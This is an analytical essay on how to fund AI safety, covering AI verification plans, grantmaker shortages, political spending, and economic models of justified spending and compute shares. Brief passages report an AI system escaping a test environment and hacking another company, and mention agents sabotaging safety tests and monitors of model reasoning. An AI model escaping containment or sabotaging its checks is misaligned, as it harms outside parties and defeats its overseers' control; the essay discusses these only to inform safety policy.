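Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously doubt that research needs billions of dollars now. Some think young fields should start with a few million, because they lack the founders, tested designs and grantmakers to use more. Others would spend billions, but mostly on politics and publicity, because they think AI companies won't use safety techniques unless they're forced to.

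### Milton's plan for AI verification

The most detailed plan for starting small comes from AI verification, which had about 15 full-time engineers in August 2026. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton asks the British government to work through UK AISI, which already tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The technical part of the plan has five steps:

1. UK AISI reviews existing projects, such as the pilot that Milton's company Amodo is building in Sheffield. Its staff could also try to fool the system, for example by disguising the training of a new model as ordinary use of a finished one. This requires no grants to outside groups.
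2. It asks AI companies which verification tools they most want. Anthropic and OpenAI have both expressed interest.
3. It makes early grants to non-profits, companies and universities, so that there are more groups to work with later.
4. It sets up its own verification team, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.
5. It hosts joint experiments in which companies and other governments test the tools and try to break them.

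The last step copies a Cold War experiment. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether they could verify compliance with the limit on test size in a treaty their countries had signed in 1974. The treaty came into force only in 1990. Milton wants British diplomats to prepare for similar experiments on AI in 2027 and to put verification on the agenda of that year's AI summit in Geneva.

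Milton suggests starting with about £10 million, but doesn't divide the sum between the steps or set conditions for moving from one step to the next. Hobbhahn at least requires groups to show results before their grants for automated research grow, which they could do to more than $100 million each. A government that followed Milton's plan would have to set its own conditions. For example, it might pay for a larger pilot only after the first one had caught most attempts to disguise training.

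Early tests are especially valuable in this field because mistakes become expensive later. If UK AISI could fool a design on a single rack of chips, it would be far better to find out before anyone installed the design in a whole data centre.

The first step would give Amodo a free review by a respected government institute, and the third might give it a grant. But the review could find that Amodo's system doesn't work, which makes the proposal more credible than a request for money alone.

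### Precedents for starting small

Milton's main precedent is UK AISI itself. The government set it up around the time of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, before most countries had anything similar. According to Milton, it was later the only government organisation outside the US that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model for safety. It also persuaded people to leave American AI companies to work in government for a time.

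This is good evidence for acting early, but not for starting with £10 million. UK AISI grew out of a government taskforce announced in 2023 with £100 million. It could also offer recruits work on the newest AI models, which many researchers already wanted to study. A verification team would have to attract hardware engineers, many of whom have probably never heard of the field.

The Alignment Project is a closer match. AISI launched it with a little over half of its eventual £27 million, from partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The large number of applications showed that many researchers already wanted to do the work before the fund grew. It is too early to know how much researchers on the 60 projects will discover.

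An older example is MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Hazell quotes the chief executive of Coefficient Giving on how MATS began. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to what was then a student side project. The programme started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several groups a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

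A funder who offered the students $100 million in 2019 would probably have wasted most of it. But MATS took about seven years to reach its present size, and Coefficient Giving thinks AI may transform society within the next few years. MATS is also a success that its funder chose to describe, and a fair test of small grants would include the side projects that received $250,000 and failed.

### The shortage of grantmakers

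A small grant can take as much work to assess as a large one, so starting many projects requires many grantmakers. Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The estimate took 20 minutes, and Hazell has little confidence in it. Including managers, advisers and people in related jobs would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90.

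If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each directs about $17 million to $33 million. At $50 billion a year, the top of Hobbhahn's range, the same number of people would each direct $830 million to $1.7 billion. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* quotes a Coefficient Giving director who expects a new AI grantmaker there to direct over $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. At those rates, spending $50 billion a year would take about 500 to 1,700 grantmakers.

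Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that were probably good enough, mostly because nobody had time to assess them. Other funders have also been short of assessors. FAR.AI had $12 million to give away, but explained in *Grantmaking* that it could consider only researchers nominated by experts because of its "limited evaluation capacity".

Grantmakers also help create projects. They look for gaps in a field, persuade people to start organisations, and help them find board members or co-founders. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who were leaving a leading AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient Giving gave them the money to start an organisation, but a grantmaker there thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if the team had been slower or had fewer staff.

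This makes it hard to interpret a statement by the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, about the lack of good projects. Apparently a few months before early 2025, Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants there, wrote that the team had been surprised by "how few excellent, shovel-ready" projects it found. In the same comment, Favaloro explained that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the team's spending for a year or two. A team that small may have found few projects partly because it had little time to look for them.

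Open Philanthropy then invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if it received enough good applications. Its commitments to the field roughly doubled in 2025, which suggests that many more projects were worth funding than the team had found earlier, unless it lowered its standards.

Both accounts of the shortage come from people with a stake in it. Hazell wrote partly to recruit grantmakers and was about to join another funder, and Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. But funders have little reason to exaggerate how many good proposals they turn down.

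New grantmakers are hard to train quickly. They need to understand a field and judge people well, so the best candidates often already do useful work in AI safety. Separating the search for ideas from the search for people can save grantmakers' time. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to run the project. It then helps find a leader and a funder.

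### Why supporters of faster spending disagree

In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Hobbhahn argues that funders helped cause the shortage of ambitious projects, because applicants who have watched them make cautious grants for years won't bother to design a project that costs $100 million. The people best able to run one have often started companies and have many other options. Hobbhahn thinks only a serious public commitment would persuade them to choose safety work.

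Some funders told Hobbhahn that they should first learn more about what such grants would pay for. Hobbhahn agrees that this would be useful but doesn't want them to wait, because more people would work out how to use the money if funders announced it now.

Very large grants would also ease the shortage of grantmakers, because a small team could oversee the roughly nine grants needed to spend $1 billion. But they would concentrate money in the few organisations that grantmakers already know, and make each bad decision more expensive.

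The two sides disagree mainly about what a funder should promise in advance. Hobbhahn's first payment is $5 million, less than half of Milton's £10 million, and Milton wants all five steps to begin soon. An engineer deciding whether to leave a chip company for AI verification would probably care whether a second project would be funded. Milton's plan might therefore work better if the government also promised more money for designs that pass their tests, a promise that would cost little if every design failed.

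### The argument for political and public campaigns

Other people think that most of the money should go outside research. In a 2026 essay on how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its money, an AI safety writer argued that research can't absorb billions of dollars, since only a few thousand people work on the dangers of AI. Film studios, advertising agencies and election campaigns already know how to spend sums like these. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign cost $1.1 billion, and a successful film can cost $200 million to $300 million to make and market.

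The essay's other main argument is that companies can ignore any safety technique the law doesn't require. Research can't create that requirement, and some problems aren't technical. For example, a military targeting system may work as designed and still need rules about when a human must approve a strike.

Most Americans tell pollsters they want safety rules for AI, but the essay argued that too few care enough to vote on the issue. In the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, AI came near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living. A documentary about the dangers of AI had earned only about $713,000 in American cinemas, from roughly 64,000 tickets.

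The writer therefore wanted billions of dollars for films, advertising and groups that organise voters. The campaign would unite people with different complaints about AI, such as parents worried about chatbots and workers worried about their jobs. Billions more would pay for lobbying and for candidates who support safety laws. The AI industry spent $105 million on lobbying the US government in 2025, while one of the main safety lobbying groups spent $310,000. The writer would use some of the rest to train grantmakers and hire researchers from AI companies at high salaries.

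Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, reached a similar conclusion with smaller sums in mind. Research reduces risk only if governments and companies act on it, but a quick estimate in Dickens's report suggests that putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% as much funding as research. A separate count from LinkedIn profiles found three times as many researchers as advocates in AI governance. Dickens would pay people to draft laws and explain the dangers to policymakers, which is far cheaper than making films.

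These arguments show that campaigns could spend billions of dollars, but not that the last billion would achieve much. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, a November 2025 list of options, put a much lower limit on spending for publicity than for AI agents that do safety research. Research money can pay for these agents as well as salaries, which weakens the claim that research can't absorb billions.

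American law is another obstacle because it bars charities, including the OpenAI Foundation, from supporting or opposing candidates for office. The foundation could pay for a documentary and some other public education, but wealthy AI company employees would have to fund election campaigns with their own money.

### Whether companies will use what researchers find

The case for spending on adoption is strongest if AI control is limited mainly by companies' willingness to use existing safety techniques, which is a hypothesis from the opening talk in *ControlConf 2026*. For example, a company might know that a human should approve an AI agent's riskiest actions, but choose not to require this because it would make the agent slower than a rival's.

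*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* gives an economic reason to take this seriously. Companies gain from some safety work because it protects their reputation and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. They should therefore keep paying for it until another dollar spent on safety would bring no more commercial benefit than another dollar on capabilities.

Suppose a company's next $1 million of safety work would save it $2 million in lawsuits and lost customers, while its next $1 million of capability research would earn $3 million. The company will choose the capability research. If a new law adds $2 million in expected fines for neglecting safety, the safety work becomes worth $4 million, and the company will pay for it without a grant.

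The model also implies that donors achieve little by funding work that companies would do anyway. They should look for research with little commercial value, or try to change the incentives. But the model is deliberately simple, and some companies' leaders and staff care about safety for its own sake, as the employees' open letter of July 2026 suggests.

Willingness to spend on safety can also change without a campaign. OpenAI announced in 2026 that one of its AI systems had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Incidents like this make customers and insurers more interested in safety, which gives companies a commercial reason to spend more on it.

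The hypothesis is untested. A good test would offer companies several techniques, measure how much each slowed or weakened their products, and record which they adopted. At the same conference, Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research warned that many current control techniques would become obsolete or need major changes if AI models stopped reasoning in text that people can monitor. If that happened, even a company willing to sacrifice a lot for safety might have no technique good enough to use.

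### What political money bought in 2026

AI safety groups and individual donors now spend far more on politics than they used to. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that they had spent $48 million on American elections by mid-October. The donors included researchers from OpenAI and Redwood Research.

Much of the money from both sides went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation, while Public First, which has significant support from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

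Their biggest fight was in June, over the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in New York. Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, who helped write the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The district may have got a supporter of safety laws either way, so Public First's spending may have made little difference to policy.

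Leading the Future also lost its most expensive competitive race in November, in which it spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent $250 million in total. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

These defeats weaken the case for putting billions into elections, since one side spent nearly twice as much as the other on a single primary and still lost. They don't prove that the money had no effect. Super PACs choose some races because they are hard to win, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans regardless of who paid for their advertisements. The results also provide little evidence about lobbying or documentaries.

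### Backlash and loss of trust

Leicht makes the most detailed case against concentrating political money in a few organisations in *The Flood*. Leicht supports spending on AI safety politics, but thinks a large, visible campaign gives opponents an easy target to raise money against, and that they may need to spend much less to cancel its effect. In the New York race, Leading the Future spent little more than half as much as Public First.

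Heavy spending can also make politicians avoid the subject, leaving them less willing to help the advocates who need them. Leicht reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on AI, because any race that attracts AI money can turn into a fight about AI.

Another danger is that safety groups use their influence against a law that would improve safety. In 2026, members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a bill that would apply the strongest state rules for advanced AI nationally and give more money to the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would override many other state laws on AI. Prominent safety groups rejected the bill, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. The groups hoped for a better deal later, and many of their allies cared more about the state laws than about the most advanced models.

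Leicht liked the bill but doubts it would have passed anyway, and worries that politicians will learn not to propose compromises. Leicht proposes funding many organisations with different politics, so that a conservative who cares about national security and a left-wing critic of large companies can each find a group to work with. That would make it harder to attack AI safety as one faction's cause, though the groups would sometimes work against each other.

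Political campaigns could damage trust in research too. In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) traced organisations that warn about AI to supporters of Anthropic. The Trump administration was also attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many AI safety donors. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration accused the movement of promoting AI "doom".

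Some critics go further and treat the funding as proof that the dangers aren't real. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) found that industry insiders and political groups were helping to spread this argument. Johnston accepts that many safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny. But an experiment's funding doesn't determine whether its result is correct, and other researchers can repeat the experiment to check.

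The attacks would probably continue even if safety donors stopped funding campaigns, since the industry has its own reasons to oppose regulation. Still, a scientist who reports that a model is dangerous will find it harder to convince a sceptical senator if the same donor pays for the research and for advertisements against the senator's party. Losing trust would do even more damage to AI verification, because rival governments have to trust the people who design the tools. Donors could reduce the problem by leaving research to funders that stay out of elections.

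Dickens thinks people worry too much about backlash, and found in earlier research that peaceful protests increased public support for a cause. If protests don't backfire, quieter forms of advocacy probably don't either, though Dickens has no direct evidence for this and is puzzled that some respected colleagues believe the opposite. But some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that had caused a political backlash.

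### Why adoption still needs research

Supporters of large research budgets can accept that adoption matters and still want to fund research first. Hobbhahn's plan, for example, ends with AI companies adopting the methods that work. If companies will give up only a little capability for safety, one solution is to develop safety methods that reduce capability less. Companies would need much less political pressure to adopt a monitor that slows an AI agent by 1% than one that slows it by 30%.

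Laws also depend on techniques. A legislature can require companies to prevent their AI agents from sabotaging their own safety tests, but the rule won't achieve much if nobody knows how to detect sabotage. Similarly, rivals won't trust an international limit on training until there are tools to verify compliance. Campaigners may win such a law suddenly, after an accident or a change of government, but engineers need time to build and test the tools.

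Donors can also pay AI companies directly to take cheap safety measures, an option on the November 2025 list. This doesn't depend on winning an election and is less likely to provoke a political backlash. The donor would have to make sure the company wasn't already planning to take the measure, and that it didn't delay other safety work in the hope of being paid for that too.

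## How much spending the risk would justify

Economists have tried to estimate how much it is worth spending to make AI less dangerous. The answer depends on the chance of disaster and how much each dollar would reduce it, and nobody has measured either. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, modelled the problem in money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled it in computing power, which AI companies must divide between safety research and more profitable uses.

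### What removing a 1% risk is worth

American government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure represents what many people together would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death.

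Jones applied the same figure to AI. Removing a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than annual American output per person, which is about $85,000. But the danger may be a decade or two away, and spread over 20 years the sum comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output.

The $100,000 figure applies only if the money removes the whole risk. If it removes only part of the risk, the justified sum falls in proportion. The table shows this for a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States.

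| Part of a 1% risk that the money removes | Worth per person | Worth to the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $100,000 | $34 trillion |
| Half | $50,000 | $17 trillion |
| A tenth | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| A hundredth | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| A thousandth | $100 | $34 billion |
| A ten-thousandth | $10 | $3.4 billion |

A programme that cost about as much as the Manhattan Project would therefore pay for itself if it removed a thousandth of a 1% risk, even counting only American lives. The table doesn't show that any programme could do this. One that removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk would be worth a tenth of its cost.

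### Jones's model

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. Consumption makes their lives better now, while safety spending makes them more likely to survive to enjoy later years. The danger comes once, after about ten years. People can't choose to go without AI, because Jones assumes somebody will develop it anyway.

They should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. At that point:

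**s ÷ (1 − s) = E × R × V**

- **s** is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk.
- **E** is the effect of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- **R** is the risk that remains.
- **V** is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

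Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01 for E, 1% for R and 180 for V. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income.

The full model assumes that each extra dollar of spending reduces the risk less than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. The table shows the best level of spending in this case and in several others that each change one assumption.

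| Case | Best spending each year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
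| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best level of spending falls to zero if money can remove only a tenth of the risk, because even the first dollar then reduces the risk too little to be worth spending. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks of up to 2% and wide ranges for the other inputs. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

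Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most cases. For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, according to an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches. That percentage is two and a half times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. Jones told Gilson that the right number is uncertain but "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

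*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid doom, even if the chance of it is very low. This is the value of removing the risk completely, so it is an upper limit on the value of a programme that only reduces it.

### Why Jones's percentages look too high

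Jones's baseline result fails the value-of-life test. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. The chance of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. People would be paying four times what the extra safety was worth to them, or almost three times if the 15.8% applies to consumption instead.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones counts ten years of spending when working out how far the risk falls, but compares the value of a life with only one year of consumption. This is equivalent to valuing each life at about $100 million. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still gives the conclusion about 1% of GDP.

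With the units corrected and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, a 1% risk would justify no spending, since the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety. A 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%, the same results that Jones gives for risks a tenth as large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though not necessarily for the next ten years.

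Large spending could also be worthwhile at a 1% risk if the money works better than Jones assumes. Jones chose the curve by imagining what a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, would achieve, so the curve is weak evidence about the first $30 billion. On Jones's curve, $30 billion would remove about 0.03% of a 1% risk, but would have to remove about 0.09% to be worth the cost. A field with 15 full-time engineers might well get three times as much risk reduction from its first dollars as the curve implies.

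The simpler equation assumes that the first dollars achieve far more than later ones. Even with the units corrected, it justifies spending about $1,000 a person over ten years, or $34 billion a year for the whole country. So the same 1% risk could justify no spending or roughly a Manhattan Project every year, depending on how much each additional dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

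The size of the risk is also disputed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones and others assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering whether it would have reasons to help them. On that view, the chance of disaster is the chance that such a system exists multiplied by the chance that it does harm, and the second could be well below 100%.

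Other considerations would raise the justified amount. Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations or to people outside the country that pays. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, argues in Clark's newsletter *Import AI 459* that extinction differs from other economic shocks because nobody is left to recover. Giving future people much weight could justify large spending on a risk far below 1%.

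### A minimum share of computing for safety

A government could also require AI companies to do more safety research themselves. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that leading American companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable.

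Publication is meant to solve a hard enforcement problem. Much research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows far more about its own work than an inspector does. If the company has to publish everything it does with its safety computing, any capability research it does there will also help its rivals. But the company may keep its best secret code out of its safety experiments, which would make them less relevant to its real systems.

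The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research. Auditors would work inside the companies and could approve some secrecy. The minimum would rise towards 25% once the rules were producing safety research without advancing capabilities too much.

Anthropic, one of the few companies to have published a comparable figure, used about 6% of its research computing for safety work in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research is only part of the company's computing, so a 25% minimum would require at least four times as much. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A low share therefore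 doesn't prove a lack of effort, and a high one might give safety researchers more computing than they can use.

These shares amount to large sums. Gan reports, citing Anthropic's stock market filing, that the company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a quarter of this spending would be about $5.6 billion a year, more than five times the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving was on track to commit to AI safety in 2026. If a few companies of this size each spent that much, their total could reach the scale of the Manhattan Project within two or three years without any grants.

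A permanent minimum may be unnecessary if the danger comes only from certain kinds of work. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests specifying which automated AI research would be dangerous and at what level. A company would have a reason to move resources to customers, new applications or safety only once it passed that threshold. This would cost less if the danger never appeared, but somebody would have to set the threshold correctly and notice in time when a company passed it.

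### Gan's model

Gan asks whether an AI company should take computing for safety research from its customers or from its capability researchers. Gan's model covers the 18 months from when AI fully automates programming to when it beats the best human experts at almost all mental work. The company's stock of computing doubles every six months. Without intervention, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

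The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Some of this risk builds up every month that a dangerous system exists, and some comes with each step towards a more capable one. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both parts from then on. The risk at any moment is **(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)**, where h is the monthly part, k is the part that comes with each step, speed is the pace of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If H is this risk added up over the whole period, the chance of permanently losing control is **1 − e^(−H)**.

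In the model, extra computing for safety has diminishing returns. Half of the learning happens without dedicated computing, for example when staff study products already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% increases total learning by only about a fifth.

In the main case, customers may lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. Capability research keeps its 50% share, so advances in capability are not delayed. The table compares a constant safety share of 14.8% with a share that starts at more than a third and falls back to 5% about halfway to the final level of capability.

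| Chance of catastrophe without intervention | With a constant safety share | With most safety work early |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

Early work is better because knowledge gained at the start protects against nearly all of the danger, compared with very little for knowledge gained near the end. Customers also lose less at the start, when the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. A simple schedule that devotes 25.8% to safety at first and 5% later gets most of the benefit, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 52.1%.

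The extra computing for safety is sometimes better taken from capability research than from customers. Slowing capability research delays the end of the period, when customers could start using the computing that research no longer needs. If they could quickly use all of it, they would lose a lot from the delay, so it is better to take computing from them now. If they couldn't, it is better to slow capability research. Slowing research is also better when it has a very large share of the computing to begin with. According to Anthropic's filing, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Based on those figures, Gan concludes that the extra safety computing should come from capability research.

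### What produces the fall from 75% to 51%

The starting risk is an assumption. The AI Futures Project gave 75% "for the sake of example", and Gan added 25% as a lower case. Gan keeps the proportional effect of safety research the same, so the total danger, H, falls by about half in every row of the table. The lower rows are therefore not independent evidence that the policy works.

The result depends more on another assumption, how well safety research works. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% also came from the AI Futures Project, but it was a guess about a policy in which independent assessors limit how much risk a company may take. Gan acknowledges that applying it to a pause is a modelling choice. If Gan had assumed that the pause would cut the risk to 30%, the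 estimated risk with early safety work would be 43%. If the assumed cut were only to 50%, the estimate would be 58%.

If safety research were a quarter as productive as assumed and the underlying danger were unchanged, the policy would barely reduce the risk. The chance of catastrophe would be 97.9% without intervention and 96.8% with a constant safety share of 14.5%. The risk without intervention is higher than 75% because the company's ordinary safety work would also be less effective.

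The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI reaches the final level, perhaps because AI systems still under control help make their successors safe. If the danger instead continues at its final rate and declines only as safety knowledge grows, the same constant share lowers the chance of catastrophe from 99.98% to 99.25%. The result therefore covers only one dangerous period, and a world that remained dangerous afterwards would need much more spending.

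The baseline also makes the questionable assumption that better models don't make safety research any more productive, even though they make capability research ten times as fast for the same computing over the 18 months. If Hobbhahn is right about automated safety research, safety research should speed up too. For this reason, the AI Futures Project expects time late in the period to be especially valuable. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive before increasing its share relative to customers' over time could be better. That seems possible if capability research speeds up tenfold.

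Gan chose the 11.5% figure and doesn't try to calculate how much customers should give up. Further increases reduce the risk by less. Tripling the sacrifice would cut the risk from 51% to 36%, but doubling it again would only cut it to 30%. Jones's arithmetic would justify almost any sacrifice. If losing control meant that everyone died, cutting the risk from 25% to 14% would be worth $1.1 million a person. But that figure depends on the same assumptions about risk and safety research.

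### Dividing the money among the six fields

Neither model limits a field's absorptive capacity, which is how quickly it can turn money or computing into useful work. In Jones's model, spending can jump to 15.8% of GDP at once. In Gan's, safety's share rises from 5% to more than a third on the first day, and there are always enough researchers with worthwhile experiments to run. A justified total is therefore the most that good projects would be worth if they existed.

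The models also give little help in choosing between fields. Jones models one sum of money, with one curve for its effect. The 1% risk includes both a superintelligence that escapes control and a criminal who uses AI to design a virus, but Jones doesn't divide it between them. Gan includes only loss of control, so early detection of disease would have no effect in Gan's model, however many lives it might save in reality.

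To divide a budget well, a funder would need to know how much the next $1 million spent in each field would reduce the risk. The money should go wherever that reduction is largest, until spending more there achieves no more than it would elsewhere. No such estimates exist for the six fields, and they would be hard to make because the fields depend on each other. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could enforce minimum computing shares within the United States, but that an international version would need hardware such as network taps. AI verification would therefore be more valuable if governments adopted the policy. AI security affects how much time a slowdown provides, since a rival that can steal the latest model doesn't need a year to catch up.

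A programme could also pass the value-of-life test overall while wasting much of its money. Suppose a funder gives $5 billion to each of the six fields, and one field cuts a 1% risk by a thousandth while the other five achieve nothing. The $30 billion programme would still pass, even though $25 billion of it had bought no safety.

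## Whether more money produces more safety research

A funder who wants more safety research can pay for more people or more AI labour. People take time to find and train, and AI labour helps only with the parts of research that AI does well.

The best test of whether AI safety can absorb more money would compare the number of people in the field before and after the large grants of 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes a spring 2026 project for the training programme MATS to estimate the staff and yearly spending of every AI safety organisation, just before "the incoming flood of 2026 funding". Nobody seems to have repeated the count yet, so the available evidence is less direct.

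### How many people training programmes produce

Many people enter AI safety through fellowships that last a few months. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 former fellows, over 200 of them from MATS. The total number of former fellows is probably higher, because MATS alone now trains several hundred people a year, but adding up each programme's graduates would count people who attended several fellowships more than once. The dataset doesn't yet show how many fellows still work in AI safety one, two or three years later.

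Training a fellow is cheap. Pivotal, a nine-week programme in London, gives each fellow a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, £2,000 for accommodation and at least £2,500 for computing. At those rates, £10 million would cover at least 800 fellows, more than the whole technical workforce McAleese counted in 2025. These figures exclude travel, offices and programme staff, but even double the cost would be tiny compared with that of the Manhattan Project.

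Mentors are much harder to add with money. Pivotal's mentors already have research to do at organisations such as Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and UK AISI. If each mentor took four fellows, 800 fellows would need 200 mentors, a third of the technical workforce in McAleese's estimate. After the nine-week fellowship, about 70% of Pivotal's recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months, during which they presumably still needed some supervision.

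Recruiting experienced people avoids part of this problem. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists several new programmes for them, including a fellowship for senior security professionals and a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders. These people need less teaching and could soon supervise others. They also cost far more than students, so a larger budget would make a real difference to this part of training.

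Fellowships also influence which fields grow. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) sorts the projects and mentors at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by research theme. Garg treats each project as a bet on where the next researchers should go. But mentors mostly offer projects in their own subjects, so a field with few mentors will probably attract few trainees, however much it needs them. Pivotal covers AI-related biosecurity and technical governance as well as technical safety. But a short fellowship is a poor way to train the chip and optics specialists that AI verification lacks, because their skills take years to learn, so that field has to hire people who already have them.

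### Safety research from outside the field

Most people who publish safety papers at the main machine learning conferences have no obvious connection to the organisations that call themselves AI safety groups. One team of researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences had accepted since 2019. The model labelled 101 papers from 2023 as AI safety and 999 from 2026, even though one of the three conferences had not yet taken place in 2026. Those 999 papers were 8.3% of the 2026 total.

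The team then searched the text of 954 of the 2026 papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link in only 150, or about 16%. The true share is somewhat higher, because the search covered only organisations on the list and could miss an acknowledgement deep in an appendix.

The field could expand quickly because hundreds of capable researchers already work on related problems. The Alignment Project's grants to economists and physicists show that some of them will take on new questions if a funder asks. But the figures also show that safety research has grown quickly without much money from dedicated funders, and a new grant adds no research if the professor would have written the same paper without it.

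The papers are also spread unevenly between subjects. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, nine about AI control and three about biological risks. Another quarter were about red teaming or making models robust to inputs designed to mislead them, work that many researchers would do without an interest in catastrophic risks. Conference papers understate the amount of work on AI control, since its researchers often publish elsewhere. Even so, a funder could probably find 100 more academics for interpretability far more easily than for AI control.

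### Which shortages leaders named

In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) answered a survey in which they could choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Their favourites included advocacy, policy and governance, and relations between the US and China. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

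The organisers also read memos attendees had written for the event, and reported broad agreement that the field lacked talent more than funding. One respondent wanted to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations, and complained that most existing fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies.

These answers come from a narrow group. One critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject, and pointed out that many had read the same memos by prominent colleagues. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The summit also took place before most of the year's large grants, so some respondents might answer differently now.

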